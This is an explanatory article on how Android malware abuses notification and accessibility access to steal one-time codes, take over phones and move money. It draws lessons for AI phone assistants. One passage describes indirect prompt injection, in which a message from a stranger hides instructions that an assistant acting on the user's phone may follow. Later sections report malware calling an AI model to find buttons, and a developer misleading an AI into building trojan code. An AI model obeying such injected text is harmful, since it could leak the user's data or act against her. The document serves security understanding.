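# What Android malware's abuse of notification and accessibility access teaches about AI assistants

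## What can an app do with notification access or accessibility access?

On Android, an app with notification access can read, dismiss and answer notifications from other apps. Smartwatches rely on this to show messages. An app with accessibility access can read the screen and tap or type for the user, which screen readers for blind people rely on. For years, banking trojans (malware that poses as a harmless app to steal bank logins or move money) have used both permissions to collect login codes and empty accounts. AI assistants on phones now have the same powers or close equivalents. How far the malware record applies to them depends on what the permissions allow and on how an attacker gets an app that has them to do harm.

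The permissions matter because Android otherwise keeps apps apart. It gives each app its own user ID, much as an office computer has a separate account for each employee, and runs each app in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of app A trying to read app B's data and failing because its user ID lacks the privileges. An attacker generally has to defeat the kernel's security to break out of this sandbox on a properly configured phone.

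Notification access and accessibility access let an app see what other apps show the user, in notifications or on the screen, and press what she could press. Neither permission breaks the sandbox, so the app still cannot open the banking app's files, but whatever the banking app displays has already left its private storage. *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14*, by the antivirus company Kaspersky, points out that malware with notification access can hijack accounts using only functions that come with Android.

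### Notification access

Originally, an app had no supported way to read another app's notifications, so developers used the accessibility interface instead. Android Police's *Android 4.3's new notification service* (2013) named two popular apps, Light Flow and Tasker, that relied on this workaround. Android 4.3, announced in July 2013, added a dedicated permission for reading notifications. On the Android Developers Blog (2013), Google suggested using it to pass notifications on to nearby Bluetooth devices.

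An app uses notification access by registering a notification listener, a component that Android calls whenever an app posts, updates or withdraws a notification. According to Android Developers' *Jelly Bean*, Google's summary of that Android release for programmers, the listener receives notifications "in full", with their content, time, priority and the app that sent them. The listener does not have to be running when a notification arrives, because it can request all outstanding notifications later, according to the current reference page, Android Developers' *NotificationListenerService*. An app can therefore read notifications that arrived before it got the permission, if the user has not cleared them.

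A listener can also dismiss one notification or all of them, or snooze one for a set time. Android Developers' guidance is to dismiss a notification only after the user has dismissed it in the listener's own app (on a watch, say), but Android doesn't enforce this and removes the notification as soon as the listener requests it. The listener can also trigger a notification's buttons, such as Reply and Archive on an email (Google's *Control notifications on Android*) or Answer and Decline on an incoming call (Android Developers' *Create a call style notification for call apps*). Through Reply, it can send a message from the user's own account in a chat app.

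*Access Notifications* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes malware that uses notification access to intercept login codes, dismiss alerts so the victim never notices them, and trigger the buttons in notifications.

The permission is off until the user turns it on. An app can open the right page of Settings, but the user has to flip the switch. On Google's Pixel phones, the page is under Special app access, then Notification access, according to Google's *Control message storage & access*. Newer Android code gives the permission a more explicit name, "Notification read, reply & control", as shown in Melby's code change *add support for Apps > Special app access*. Android warns the user that the app "will be able to read all notifications", including contact names, photos and the text of messages, and that it can press buttons, "including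 answering phone calls". Google's wording of the warning appears in e Foundation's *Clarify string for translation*, a public copy of an Android code change. The app can also turn Do Not Disturb on or off.

Some apps get notification access without asking the user. The Android Open Source Project's *Notification access and notification listener policy*, part of its documentation for cars, describes how a manufacturer can name an app as a default listener, which then receives all incoming notifications unless the user switches it off in Settings. But Android ignores listeners that run in a work profile, the separate area of a phone that an employer manages, and since Android 12 an app can limit its request to certain kinds of notification, such as conversations.

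End-to-end encryption hides a message from everyone between the two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt it to display it. Google warns that any app with permission to read texts or notifications can then read the message. The app that posts the notification decides how much to include. Signal, for example, lets users show the sender's name and the message, the name only, or neither, according to an April 2026 description by the digital-rights group EFF. With the last option, an app that reads notifications gets little more than the fact that a message has arrived.

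### Accessibility access

To help a blind customer pay a bill in a banking app, a screen reader has to detect every label, field and button on the screen, and whether a box is ticked, so that it can read them aloud. It also has to detect when the screen changes, and press the buttons she chooses because she cannot see where to tap. It has to do all this in every app on the phone, including those designed without blind people in mind.

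Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* lists as examples the screen reader TalkBack, voice control, and Switch Access, which replaces the touchscreen for people who cannot use one. An accessibility service receives the screen as a tree of elements, each with its text and state. It can click on any element that accepts clicks, scroll a list, swipe, or press Back. It receives events from every app unless the developer restricts it to named ones, according to Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*.

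The full reference page, Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, lists much broader abilities. A service can take screenshots, lock the screen, answer and hang up calls, enter text, draw its own content on top of another app, and observe key presses before the rest of the system gets them. Each ability has a legitimate use. For example, someone who cannot lift a hand to the phone may still want to take a call. But together they cover nearly everything an owner does with a phone, which is look at it, tap it and type on it. Kaspersky similarly says that the app can see everything on the screen and perform any action on the user's behalf. The documentation does list one obstacle, which is that a screenshot fails if the window contains secure content.

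An app with accessibility access can also do much of what notification access allows, because it can open the list of notifications and read it like any other screen. Light Flow and Tasker already used the accessibility interface to get notifications before Android 4.3.

Here too the user has to turn the service on in Settings, and it then runs in the background until she turns it off or it disables itself. One user described Android's severe warning in *Accessibility menu having full control of your device*, a post on a forum for GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. Android had asked for "full control" of the phone, with a notice that this suits accessibility apps but not most others. The user had only wanted to turn on an accessibility menu and wondered whether this was a security concern.

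Google's statements about which apps should use accessibility services do not quite match. The Android Developers page reserves these services for helping users with disabilities, but Google's app store policy, *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, permits them for "a wide range of applications". The policy counts only screen readers, switch, voice and braille systems and similar aids as accessibility tools. Other apps, such as password managers and antivirus software, have to disclose what data they collect through the service and get the user's consent. Users can therefore see the same severe warning for a respectable app that has nothing to do with disability, which presumably makes them more likely to dismiss the warning next time.

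### One-time codes

A one-time code is a short-lived number that confirms a login or a payment. The bank asks for it in addition to the password because a thief who has learned the password probably does not have the phone. An app on the phone that can read the code defeats this protection. Whether an app can read the code depends on how the code gets to the phone.

Many codes come by text message. The messaging app posts the text as a notification, so an app with notification access can read the code. An app with accessibility access can also read it once the notification or the message is on the screen. (A separate permission lets apps read text messages directly, but Google restricted it in 2019.) If a code comes by email, an app with notification access can read it only if it appears in the notification's preview. If the code is further down, an app needs accessibility access to read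 it when the user opens the email.

Authenticator apps generate codes on the phone itself, so there is normally no notification containing the code for a malicious app to read. An app with accessibility access can still read the code from the authenticator's screen. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017) lists a trojan called GodFather that took codes from Google Authenticator in this way. A bank that moves its customers from text messages to an authenticator app therefore protects them against malicious notification listeners, but much less against malware that reads the screen.

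Suppose a customer sets up a payment in her bank's app, and the bank texts her a code to confirm it. Her messaging app stores the text, and the sandbox protects that copy. But the messaging app also posts a notification containing the code, which puts the code outside the sandbox. Android shows her the notification and passes it to every app with notification access, which may include the app for her watch. Those apps receive the code unless redaction (the system's removal of sensitive text from a notification before an app receives it) takes it out. When she types the code into the bank's app, the bank checks that it matches and has not expired, makes the payment and cancels the code. If she had ignored the text, the code would have expired anyway. The message stays on her phone, but the code in it no longer works.

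Suppose one of the apps with notification access on a user's phone is a trojan. It gets her one-time code as early as she does and can remove the notification before she looks. The thief can't move money with the code alone. He also needs her password, which he has to get some other way, and he has to start a login or payment himself and enter the code before it expires.

A trojan with accessibility access can carry out much more of the theft itself. It can record the password as the user types it. Kaspersky describes the malware making a transfer inside the banking app and confirming it with the code from the text message, all on the user's own phone and in their usual banking app. The code's expiry time is a good defence against a thief who finds the code an hour later, but it does little to stop these trojans. They can read the code when it arrives, and any limit long enough for a person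 to find a text and copy out a number is ample for software.

### Hostile apps and misled ones

In all of these cases, the app's developers set out to rob its user. They have to get the app onto the phone and then get the user to grant the permission. Many rely on sideloading, which means installing an Android app from outside an app store, typically from a file the user downloads from a website. Kaspersky notes that moderators scrutinise how apps in Google's store use accessibility access, a check that sideloaded apps never go through. Malware also appears in official stores, but at a much lower rate.

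A phone assistant is an AI system that reads a phone's content and acts in its apps at the user's request. A user might ask it to go through the morning's messages and reply to the one about dinner. To do that, it must be able to read notifications or the screen, and to send a reply or tap the screen, whether through notification and accessibility access or through an equivalent built in by the manufacturer. Its makers don't intend to steal from the user, and the user has good reason to turn it on.

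An assistant that reads a user's messages is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if the user had given them. The language model inside the assistant receives the user's request and the text of her messages as one sequence of words, and it cannot reliably tell which words carry her authority. A stranger can therefore send her a message that the assistant may mistake for a command. Because the assistant can act on her phone, it may then give away information or do something she never asked for. Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate powers. The Android Open Source Project uses the term when warning developers against files that every app can access.

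Android can't always tell a malicious app from a misled assistant, since in both cases an app with permission to press a button has pressed it. Store review, sideloading warnings and the permission screen are meant to help people keep malicious apps from getting this access, and they fail when someone trusts an app they shouldn't have. With a misled assistant, a user can be right to trust the app and still be harmed, because the attack comes in a message that can arrive weeks after she grants access, from someone who never had to install anything.

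Someone who attacks an AI assistant by sending it a message has less power than the author of a trojan, who wrote the code and can use everything the permission allows at any time. The sender has to wait until the assistant reads the message, and can then get it to do only what it is able to do and doesn't refuse. If the assistant asks the user before it sends money, the sender also needs her approval.

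## How did malware get round Android's limit on reading text messages?

Malware got round the limit by reading the notification instead of the message. In early 2019, Google Play began removing apps that asked to read users' texts without an approved reason. It did not similarly limit access to notifications, which usually include the contents of the text. By June 2019, fake cryptocurrency apps on Google Play were stealing one-time codes from notifications, as the Slovak security company ESET described in *Fake cryptocurrency app uses new 2FA bypass technique*.

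### What Google Play's rule required

Android has separate permissions for reading texts, sending them and seeing the call log. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* describes inattentive users who granted these permissions to every app that asked and rarely revoked them. In October, Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced that only a user's chosen default app for texts or calls would be able to read texts or see the call log.

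Developers of existing apps had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form explaining why they needed them. Bankhead (2019) announced in January, in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, that over the next few weeks Google would remove apps whose developers had done neither. Developers who had submitted the form got until 9 March, which is why some accounts date the rule to January and others to March. Reviewers considered whether an average user would understand why the app needed her messages, and whether it could do the same job with less access. For example, an app that only wanted to confirm a phone number could use SMS Retriever, which gives an app only the text meant for it.

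The exemptions were fairly broad. Under Google's policy, default texting, calling and assistant apps can apply for access. Google also allows temporary exceptions for uses such as backup, caller ID, smartwatch companion apps, task automation and payments confirmed by text, if the app has no other way to do its job. Keyboards and call recorders do not qualify. Some legitimate apps lost features as a result. XDA Developers reported that Google refused access to ACR Call Recorder and to EasyJoin Pro, an app for sending texts from another device. Google also refused Tasker, an automation app that had once read notifications through the accessibility interface, but approved it after adding automation to the exceptions.

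Bankhead presented the rule as a way to keep user data safe and did not mention login codes. But an app that can read texts can read the codes in them, and ESET credits the rule with taking this method away from apps that steal passwords. The rule also covered sending texts. A malware family called Bread, or Joker, had run up victims' phone bills by texting premium numbers. According to Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2020), Bread's developers largely switched from this to another form of phone-bill fraud after the rule came in and Google's malware scanner improved.

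Ahn (2020) reports in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps with access to texts and call logs fell by 98%. Most of those apps were presumably harmless, so the drop is weak evidence of how much theft the rule prevented. The rule also applied only to Google Play. Android still had the permission, and a sideloaded app could still request it.

### The fake BtcTurk apps

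The apps that ESET found imitated BtcTurk, a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange. When the user opened one, it asked for notification access and then showed a fake login form, which sent her password to the attackers. The app then displayed an error message in Turkish saying that the service was down for maintenance because of a change in text-message verification, and that she would be notified when it was working again. A victim who believed this had no reason for a while to try again or complain to the exchange.

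Meanwhile, the app sent the attackers the text of every notification from her messaging and email apps, even if she had set her phone to hide notifications on the lock screen. The attackers could also dismiss notifications and silence the ringer, which could keep a customer from noticing a login code she had not asked for and realising that someone else had her password.

The first of the apps went up on Google Play on 7 June 2019, and more than 50 people installed it before ESET reported it. A second, apparently from different attackers, went up on 11 June and had fewer than 50 installs when ESET reported it the next day. After Google removed it, the same attackers uploaded a replacement with the same icon and screenshots, and ESET reported that one on 13 June. Google quickly took down all three. ESET published its account on 17 June and called the apps the first known malware to get round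 the new rule.

The week before, ESET had analysed a similar app that imitated another Turkish exchange, Koineks. ESET attributed it to whoever made the BtcTurk app of 7 June. The Koineks app also took codes from text and email notifications, but it couldn't dismiss the notifications or silence the phone. ESET concluded that the attackers were still refining the technique.

Notification access also exposed codes that exchanges sent by email, which the attackers could not get with the text-message permission they had lost. It covers every app that posts notifications, and the fake apps looked specifically for email apps as well as messaging apps. The method was less reliable for email, because the code may be too far down the message to appear in the notification.

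### How many people this reached

There may have been very few victims. By ESET's figures, the BtcTurk apps of 7 and 11 June had perhaps a hundred installs between them. ESET gives no figures for the replacement or the Koineks app, and it doesn't say how many of the people who installed the apps granted notification access, had an account at the exchange or lost money.

However, the small numbers are weak evidence of how common the technique was. ESET caught the apps within days, and they were useful only against customers of one exchange, whose real app was available only in Turkey. The figures also leave out any app that nobody caught. The case does show that Google Play accepted such apps within about three months of the March deadline, and that two apparently separate groups were using the method in the same week.

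Other apps used the technique to add charges to people's phone bills rather than to steal cryptocurrency, and they reached far more people. Some phone companies let customers subscribe to a paid service on a web page and add the charge to their bill. The customer opens the page over mobile data, presses a button and sometimes enters a code that arrives by text. Microsoft's *Toll fraud malware* (2022) describes malware that completes these steps without the user seeing the page. The service then texts the customer about the charge and how to cancel it, but malware with notification access can also remove the notification for that text.

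The security company Trend Micro described an early case in 2019, in *Fake Photo Beautification Apps on Google Play Can Read SMS Verification Code*. Yellow Camera was a working photo app that also took verification codes from notifications. Some reviewers on Google Play complained that they had lost phone credit. Trend Micro thought the method might be a response to Google's controls. In 2021, the antivirus company McAfee found a much larger group of apps, which it named Etinu. They posed as photo editors, wallpapers and puzzles, and people had downloaded them more than 700,000 times, according to Ryu and Pak's *Clever Billing Fraud Applications on Google Play*. The apps read incoming texts through notification access, so they didn't need the permission that Google had restricted. Their developers had submitted clean versions for review and added the malicious code in later updates.

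The 700,000 figure is thousands of times ESET's count, though it is also a count of downloads, not victims. These apps also came through Google's own store. Microsoft adds that toll fraud made up 34.8% of installs of harmful apps from Google Play in the first quarter of 2022, second only to spyware. That figure doesn't measure notification abuse, because toll-fraud malware has other ways to get codes and some services don't require one.

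### Beyond stealing codes

Attackers can use notification access to get more than one-time codes. MITRE ATT&CK lists about a dozen malware families that used notifications, including Corona Updates, which collected messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and Threema. The old text-message permission would not have given access to those messages.

FlixOnline, a fake Netflix app on Google Play, answered notifications as well as reading them. Hazum, Melnykov and Wenik (2021) found in *New Wormable Android Malware Spreads by Creating Auto-Replies to Messages in WhatsApp* that when a WhatsApp message arrived, the app hid the notification and replied with an offer of two free months of Netflix and a link. According to SecurityWeek, the link led to a fake Netflix site that asked for login and card details.

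If a coworker messaged someone who had FlixOnline on her phone, he would get the offer within moments, from her real account and in their usual conversation, and she might not know that he had written. The attackers did not need her WhatsApp password or any flaw in WhatsApp. They could also change the reply from their own server, and Hazum and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, warned that the same method could spread malware or false information.

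About 500 people downloaded FlixOnline over two months before Google removed it. SecurityWeek pointed out that nobody knows how far it spread after that. The download count leaves out everyone who received a reply, some of whom may have entered their card details without installing the app.

*Uprooting Mandrake*, a 2020 investigation by the security company Bitdefender, describes a more elaborate spyware operation that had gone unnoticed for four years. Mandrake could forward all of a victim's notifications to the attackers, hide them from her, turn down the volume and block calls. Once it had accessibility access, it could grant itself the other permissions it needed, including notification access, without having to persuade the user.

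Mandrake's developers added these notification features in a version that began spreading in July 2018, three months before Google announced its rule, so they were not reacting to it. Mandrake also gained access to text messages by making itself the phone's default texting app, and it kept displaying incoming texts so that the user would not notice the change. Google's rule reserves access to texts for default texting apps, but it would have done little against Mandrake anyway, because the apps on Google Play were working programs, such as a currency converter, with just enough hidden code to fetch the spyware from elsewhere.

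Bitdefender found seven of these apps, each with hundreds or thousands of downloads, and estimated that the wave from 2018 to 2020 had tens of thousands of victims. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, later listed five more that appeared on Google Play in 2022. One, AirFS, had 30,305 downloads, and the others had fewer than 1,000 each.

### How easily apps could still steal texted codes

Security companies report the malware they happen to catch, but Lei, Nan and colleagues looked systematically for ways one app could steal codes meant for another on the same phone. Their paper for the 2021 NDSS security conference, *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers*, assumes that the attacker has an ordinary app on the victim's phone and knows her number. He starts logging in to her account on his own device, her phone receives the code, and the app sends it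 to him.

With many apps, the attacker would not need the victim's password. Of the 100 most popular communication apps on Google Play in May 2020, 24 let people log in with only a texted code. The attacker has to know the victim's phone number, so the researchers expected targeted attacks rather than mass campaigns.

The researchers first tested users. They recruited 214 people online and had them sign up for an invented chat app on a simulated phone. A code arrived during the sign-up, as people would expect, but it was for a Telegram account. The four groups saw either an Android phone or an iPhone, with or without the shortcuts that fill in a code automatically. Depending on the group, 45% to 71% of people gave the code to the fake app. The shortcuts made no significant difference, even though the Android one named the app that would receive the code, "FunnyChat". People may be more careful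 on their own phones than in a paid online task, so the percentages are probably a rough guide at best.

In a separate survey, the researchers showed 57 Android users the prompt for permission to send and view texts. Of these users, 91% understood that the app could read all their messages, but only 39% realised that it could also get into their WhatsApp or Telegram accounts.

The researchers then turned to the functions that deliver a code directly to the right app, including SMS Retriever, which Google had recommended as a replacement for the restricted permission. They scanned 140,586 Android apps, each with more than 50,000 downloads. Software picked out 129 that might be vulnerable, and the team's tests confirmed that 36 were, including Telegram and KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app. An attacker could have the code delivered to his own app, which needed only permission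 to use the internet. The flaw exposed more than 230 million installs of the 36 apps, but the study did not look for actual thefts. Telegram and KakaoTalk both fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Finally, Lei and colleagues tested Google Play's review. Google rejected an app that asked to read texts without meeting the rule's conditions. It took several days to approve an app that did meet them, but then accepted within hours an update that let the app secretly upload the user's texts. The researchers made sure that it did so only on their own test phones. They also submitted an app that did nothing except ask for notification access, and Google accepted it without extra checks or delay.

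Android made notification access harder to grant than access to texts, because the user had to find the app on a page in Settings instead of just pressing Allow. Yet Google Play manually reviewed only the apps that requested access to texts, not those that requested notification access. Three years after the BtcTurk apps, Microsoft noted that apps could still ask to read and dismiss notifications "without needing to justify this behavior".

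## How did banking trojans turn accessibility access into control of the phone?

Banking trojans used accessibility access to press the buttons that grant other permissions. Once a trojan had persuaded a user to turn on accessibility access, it could often get the other permissions without her. It could also turn off the phone's malware scanner and keep her out of the settings page where she might remove it. Later trojans made payments from the victim's own phone, which banks find harder to recognise as fraud than a login from an unfamiliar device.

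### Cerberus

In June 2019, the security company ThreatFabric found a banking trojan called Cerberus for rent on underground forums. Its developers said they had used it privately for two years. According to ThreatFabric's *Cerberus* (2019), they also had a Twitter account, where they posted promotional videos and mocked antivirus companies. Criminals who rented Cerberus could commit fraud without developing the malware themselves.

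The copies of Cerberus ThreatFabric listed posed as Flash Player. When the victim first opened the app, it hid its icon and asked for accessibility access. If she agreed, it gave itself permission, without any further action from her, to send texts and make calls. It also turned off Play Protect, Google's built-in malware scanner. Its operators could then read her texts, forward her calls, and install or remove apps.

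Accessibility access also let Cerberus detect which app the victim had open. If the app was on its target list, Cerberus covered it with a fake login page, called an overlay, and the victim typed their password into that. The only list ThreatFabric found in use had 30 apps. Fifteen belonged to French, American and Japanese banks, and the rest included Gmail, WhatsApp and Uber.

ThreatFabric considered Cerberus's features fairly ordinary for a banking trojan and noted that some rivals already offered remote control of the phone. Cerberus could steal a password and a texted code, but the thief still had to use them from another device. Banks had become better at detecting logins from unfamiliar devices and from devices set up to imitate the customer's.

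A new version of Cerberus appeared in mid-January 2020. ThreatFabric's *2020* (2020) describes how it could start TeamViewer, a legitimate remote support program, and let a criminal operate the phone from elsewhere. The group behind the Retefe trojan had used TeamViewer in the same way in 2016. The new Cerberus also showed a fake lock screen to steal the victim's PIN or unlock pattern. ThreatFabric concluded that Cerberus's developers wanted to be able to unlock the phone when the victim was not using it.

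The third addition let Cerberus read codes from Google Authenticator. When the app was open, Cerberus could copy what was on the screen and send it to its operators.

Suppose a victim leaves her phone charging overnight. A criminal who has her PIN can unlock it, open her banking app and log in with the password she typed into the overlay. If the bank also requires a code from an authenticator app, he can open that too. The bank receives the correct password and code from her usual phone, and she doesn't find out until she checks her balance.

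However, TechRadar quoted ThreatFabric as saying that the version with the code-reading feature was "still in the test phase" and reported that nobody had yet offered it on hacking forums. TechSpot's *ThreatFabric* likewise found no evidence of extensive use. ThreatFabric's discovery showed that a trojan could take codes from an authenticator, but not that criminals were doing so on any scale in early 2020.

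### Leaked code and automated payments

Rented trojans seldom last more than a year or two, according to ThreatFabric, because their authors give up or get arrested. Anubis, the main trojan for rent before Cerberus, stayed in use after its author stopped renting it out. Its source code leaked after his alleged arrest, and ThreatFabric saw a huge increase in Anubis samples, even though the new users got no support or updates.

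The source code of Cerberus leaked too. By April 2021, criminals had used the two leaks to make private versions aimed at countries such as Poland, Spain, Turkey and Italy, according to ThreatFabric's *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* (2021). The company also found that the list of apps that trojans targeted with overlays had grown by 129% since 2019. Besides the leaks, two other changes probably contributed to this growth. Other criminals had begun to specialise in getting trojans onto phones, and rising cryptocurrency prices had made wallet apps more attractive targets.

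One group spread a private version of Anubis through Google Play, using apps that posed as QR code scanners. The apps contained no trojan when Google reviewed them, but later downloaded it to phones the group considered suitable. The apps kept reappearing for 13 months despite ThreatFabric's reports to Google, and infected at least 30,000 devices. A criminal could therefore reach many people with a trojan built from leaked code.

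By then, some trojans no longer needed a person to operate the phone. Gustuff could open a banking app, log in, check the balance and transfer money to an account the criminals controlled. It paused between steps to look more like a human customer. ThreatFabric counted 757 stolen logins in one week from one of Gustuff's four active networks of infected phones, along with attempted transfers in countries including the UK, Canada and Australia. ThreatFabric did not report how many of the transfers succeeded.

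Another trojan, Medusa, could change what the victim typed. If she was paying her landlord, it could replace his account number with a criminal's while she filled in the form. She would then confirm the payment with a genuine code, believing it was going to her landlord. ThreatFabric called this kind of attack very successful but gave no figures. A one-time code gives little protection here unless the bank also tells the customer where the money is going, through a channel the trojan cannot alter.

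### FluBot

FluBot, active since December 2020, used its victims' phones to find more victims. The German security company SRLabs received a copy in July 2021 through a text sent to German mobile numbers, and published its analysis as *When your phone gets sick* (2021). That text mentioned a missed voicemail, while others mentioned a parcel. The link led to a website that imitated a company such as DHL, FedEx or T-Mobile and offered an app to download. One version of the site told visitors that their phone was infected with FluBot and offered the app as a way to remove it.

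Android showed several warnings before it installed FluBot, which then asked for accessibility and notification access. If the victim agreed, FluBot uploaded her contacts to its operators' server. The server sent back phone numbers and messages, and her phone texted the same kind of link to those numbers.

FluBot used accessibility access to make itself the default texting app, a role the Mandrake spyware had also taken. It covered part of Google's Messages app so the victim would not see the texts her phone had sent.

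Like Cerberus, FluBot stole passwords with overlays. If an overlay didn't work, FluBot could record what the victim typed into the real banking app, so there was no fake page to notice. It was also hard to remove, because it pressed Back as soon as she opened its page in Settings. It could turn off Play Protect on its operators' command. SRLabs pointed out that resetting the phone is sometimes the only simple way to remove such malware.

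SRLabs concluded that most active banking trojans were abusing accessibility access, though it did not estimate how many phones FluBot infected. It also concluded that Android had no way to prevent this abuse while keeping the access useful to disabled people. SRLabs wanted Google to make people confirm twice, after a clear warning, before they gave a newly installed app accessibility access.

### What thousands of samples could do

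Xu, Yao and colleagues studied accessibility malware at a much larger scale in *DVa* (USENIX Security 2024). From August to December 2022, they collected 9,850 samples of suspicious apps from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Each sample requested accessibility access, and at least five antivirus programs had flagged it.

Such malware is difficult to study because it often doesn't contain all of its attacks. It checks which apps are on the phone and then downloads the code for attacking those it can. It may therefore show little malicious behaviour on an analyst's test phone, which has few apps. The researchers' tool, DVa, made it appear to the malware that 37,000 popular apps were installed and that someone was opening them. When the malware responded, DVa recorded which apps it targeted and analysed what it could do to each one.

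The researchers checked DVa against 20 samples they had analyzed by hand. It found 206 of the 220 targets, counting an app once for each malware family that targeted it, and all 55 of the methods those families used to protect themselves or extend their access. It missed targets when a trojan disguised its target list in an unusual way, as Anubis did.

DVa identified targets for 4,291 of the 9,850 samples. Most of the others could no longer reach their operators' servers, so the researchers could not see what they would have downloaded. The remaining 945 samples had no known targets. The researchers examined ten of these by hand and found that six were utilities, such as file managers, that used accessibility access for convenience. The antivirus programs had evidently flagged some apps that were not designed to steal.

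The samples targeted 215 apps, 159 of them banking apps. Only five were authenticator apps, including Google's and Microsoft's, but 70% of the samples with known targets targeted them. In one family, Bianlian, 471 of 545 samples could steal codes from Google Authenticator. This feature had become common less than three years after ThreatFabric saw Cerberus's developers testing it.

Automated payments were less common than login theft, at least against banks. Of the 3,579 samples that targeted banking apps, 3,296 could steal logins and 755 could carry out transactions. For cryptocurrency apps, 787 of 1,130 samples could carry out transactions, probably in part because cryptocurrency payments are very hard to reverse. ThreatFabric had also noted that banks tend to have different apps in different countries, while a wallet app is usually the same everywhere, so criminals have to prepare only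 one attack for it.

Once installed, nearly all the malware resisted removal:

| What the malware could do | Share of the 9,850 samples |
|---|---|
| Stop the user from withdrawing accessibility access | 92% |
| Stop the user from looking up or uninstalling the app | 92% |
| Turn off device protection such as Play Protect | 89% |
| Give itself further permissions | 49% |
| Uninstall other apps | 42% |
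| Stop the user from switching off or restarting the phone | 19% |

About half of the samples could therefore turn one permission into several, as Cerberus did in 2019. Very few made themselves a device administrator, a role that gives an app even more control. Xu and colleagues think malware developers avoided this because antivirus programs treat it as a strong sign of malware. They suggest that few samples interfered with restarting for a similar reason, since a phone that won't switch off would make its owner suspicious.

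These percentages describe copies of malware, not how many phones were infected. A copy that never reached a victim counts as much as one used to steal from hundreds of people, and a family with many slightly different copies has more influence on the totals.

DVa also found that a Cerberus sample downloaded code for making automatic payments from 12 apps not previously known to be targets, including the American banking app Chime. In 2019, ThreatFabric had described Cerberus as lacking such advanced features.

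The researchers then tried 14 samples on Android 13, which was new at the time. Four failed to install because their code was incompatible. Play Protect blocked eight of the other ten until the researchers added one trivial file to each. All ten then did everything they had done on Android 9. This small test suggests that Android 13 did little to restrain a trojan that already had accessibility access. Because the test assumed that the user had granted that access, it didn't measure whether Android 13 made people less likely to do so.

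App developers can limit this abuse themselves. Android 14 lets an app hide chosen parts of its screen from accessibility services that Google has not approved as aids for disabled people. When Xu and colleagues tested 11 leading authenticator apps, only 2FAS and Dashlane hid their codes this way. If an accessibility service tried to interact with the cryptocurrency app Coinbase, the app asked the user to shake the phone to allow it. Malware that can imitate a tap can't physically shake the phone.

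### Trojans in 2026

The security company Zimperium tracked 34 active families of banking malware during 2025, according to its report *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026). Two trojans that researchers described in 2026 still follow much the same pattern as Cerberus.

Zimperium's *Rokarolla* (June 2026) describes a trojan that targets 217 banking and cryptocurrency apps. Websites offer it disguised as TikTok or Google Chrome. The victim first installs an app disguised as Play Protect, which then installs the trojan. The trojan asks for accessibility access and for permission to read texts and handle notifications. It can then steal the victim's PIN with a fake lock screen, cover her banking apps with fake login pages, and record what she types. If she copies a cryptocurrency wallet address, Rokarolla can replace it with a criminal's address before she pastes it.

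Rokarolla also makes it hard for the bank to reach her. It becomes the default app for texts and calls, so it can intercept codes and block a call from the fraud department. It can also silence the phone. Earlier malware had similar abilities. The fake BtcTurk apps dismissed notifications and silenced the ringer in 2019, and Mandrake could block calls before that. So there has not been much of the "shift from data theft to victim isolation" that Jason Soroko, a security executive, describes in *Rokarolla Trojan Combines Banking Fraud With Device Surveillance* (Mascellino, 2026). Rokarolla combines these abilities with direct attacks on a long list of financial apps.

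Rokarolla accepts 137 different commands from its operators, compared with the 107 Zimperium had counted in an earlier trojan called HOOK (The Hacker News, 2026). The count is a poor measure of how dangerous Rokarolla is, because several commands may do nearly the same thing. Zimperium's report lists three just for dealing with Play Protect. The Hacker News's statement that accessibility access "drives the whole attack chain" is more informative. Zimperium does not say how many people Rokarolla has infected or how much money they have lost.

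The other trojan, RemControl, has targeted customers of more than 30 banks in Canada and five countries in Western Europe and the Middle East since July 2026. *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android Devices* (Coker, 2026) reports these findings by the security company Group-IB. A fake Google Play page in victims' own language offers a television app called TVTap. The app they download stops Play Protect from interfering and installs the trojan, which immediately requests accessibility access.

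If the victim agrees, RemControl gives its operator full control of the phone. It can cover the banking app with a page that asks for her PIN, mobile banking code or card's expiry date, depending on the bank. It can also send the operator the layout of everything on the screen, including each button's position and text. FluBot kept people from reaching the button to uninstall it. RemControl also keeps them from reaching the factory reset, which SRLabs had recommended as a last resort.

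RemControl's developer seems to have had an AI assistant write much of the software that runs the operation, including the fake bank pages. Group-IB could examine this closely because the developer had accidentally left the documentation exposed. The documentation describes stealing a victim's details as completing a quiz. The developer had probably told the assistant that the software was for parents who wanted to monitor their children's phones, so Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026) describes the AI as an unknowing builder. AI may have made the trojan cheaper to produce, but RemControl works like its predecessors on the victim's phone.

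### Trojans that use an AI model

RatHat, which Zimperium's researchers described in September 2026, uses an AI model during the attack itself. It reaches victims through texts and advertisements that lead to fake download pages. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the app then presses victims to turn on accessibility access by claiming they need it to fix a made-up network restriction or to receive money. Poireault (2026), in *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data*, calls the malware Chinese-made, and the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *新型安卓恶意木马RatHat现身，引入AI识别能力* (2026), reports that it mainly targets Chinese-speaking users.

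RatHat sends a description of the victim's screen to a popular AI assistant, which Zimperium did not name. The assistant can reply with the position of a button, the text on it, or an instruction to scroll down. RatHat can then tap or scroll accordingly. Earlier trojans such as Gustuff followed steps written in advance for a particular bank's app.

The DVa study gives some idea of how much work this could save. For each technique used against an app, the malware samples averaged 19 operations to check what was on the screen and two to act on it. For banking apps, there were 29 checks. Most of the effort therefore went into recognising the right page and button, the task RatHat gives to the model. If a bank moves its transfer button, a fixed script may stop working until someone rewrites it, but a model can probably find the button in its new place. The same goes for a settings page that looks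 different on Samsung and Xiaomi phones.

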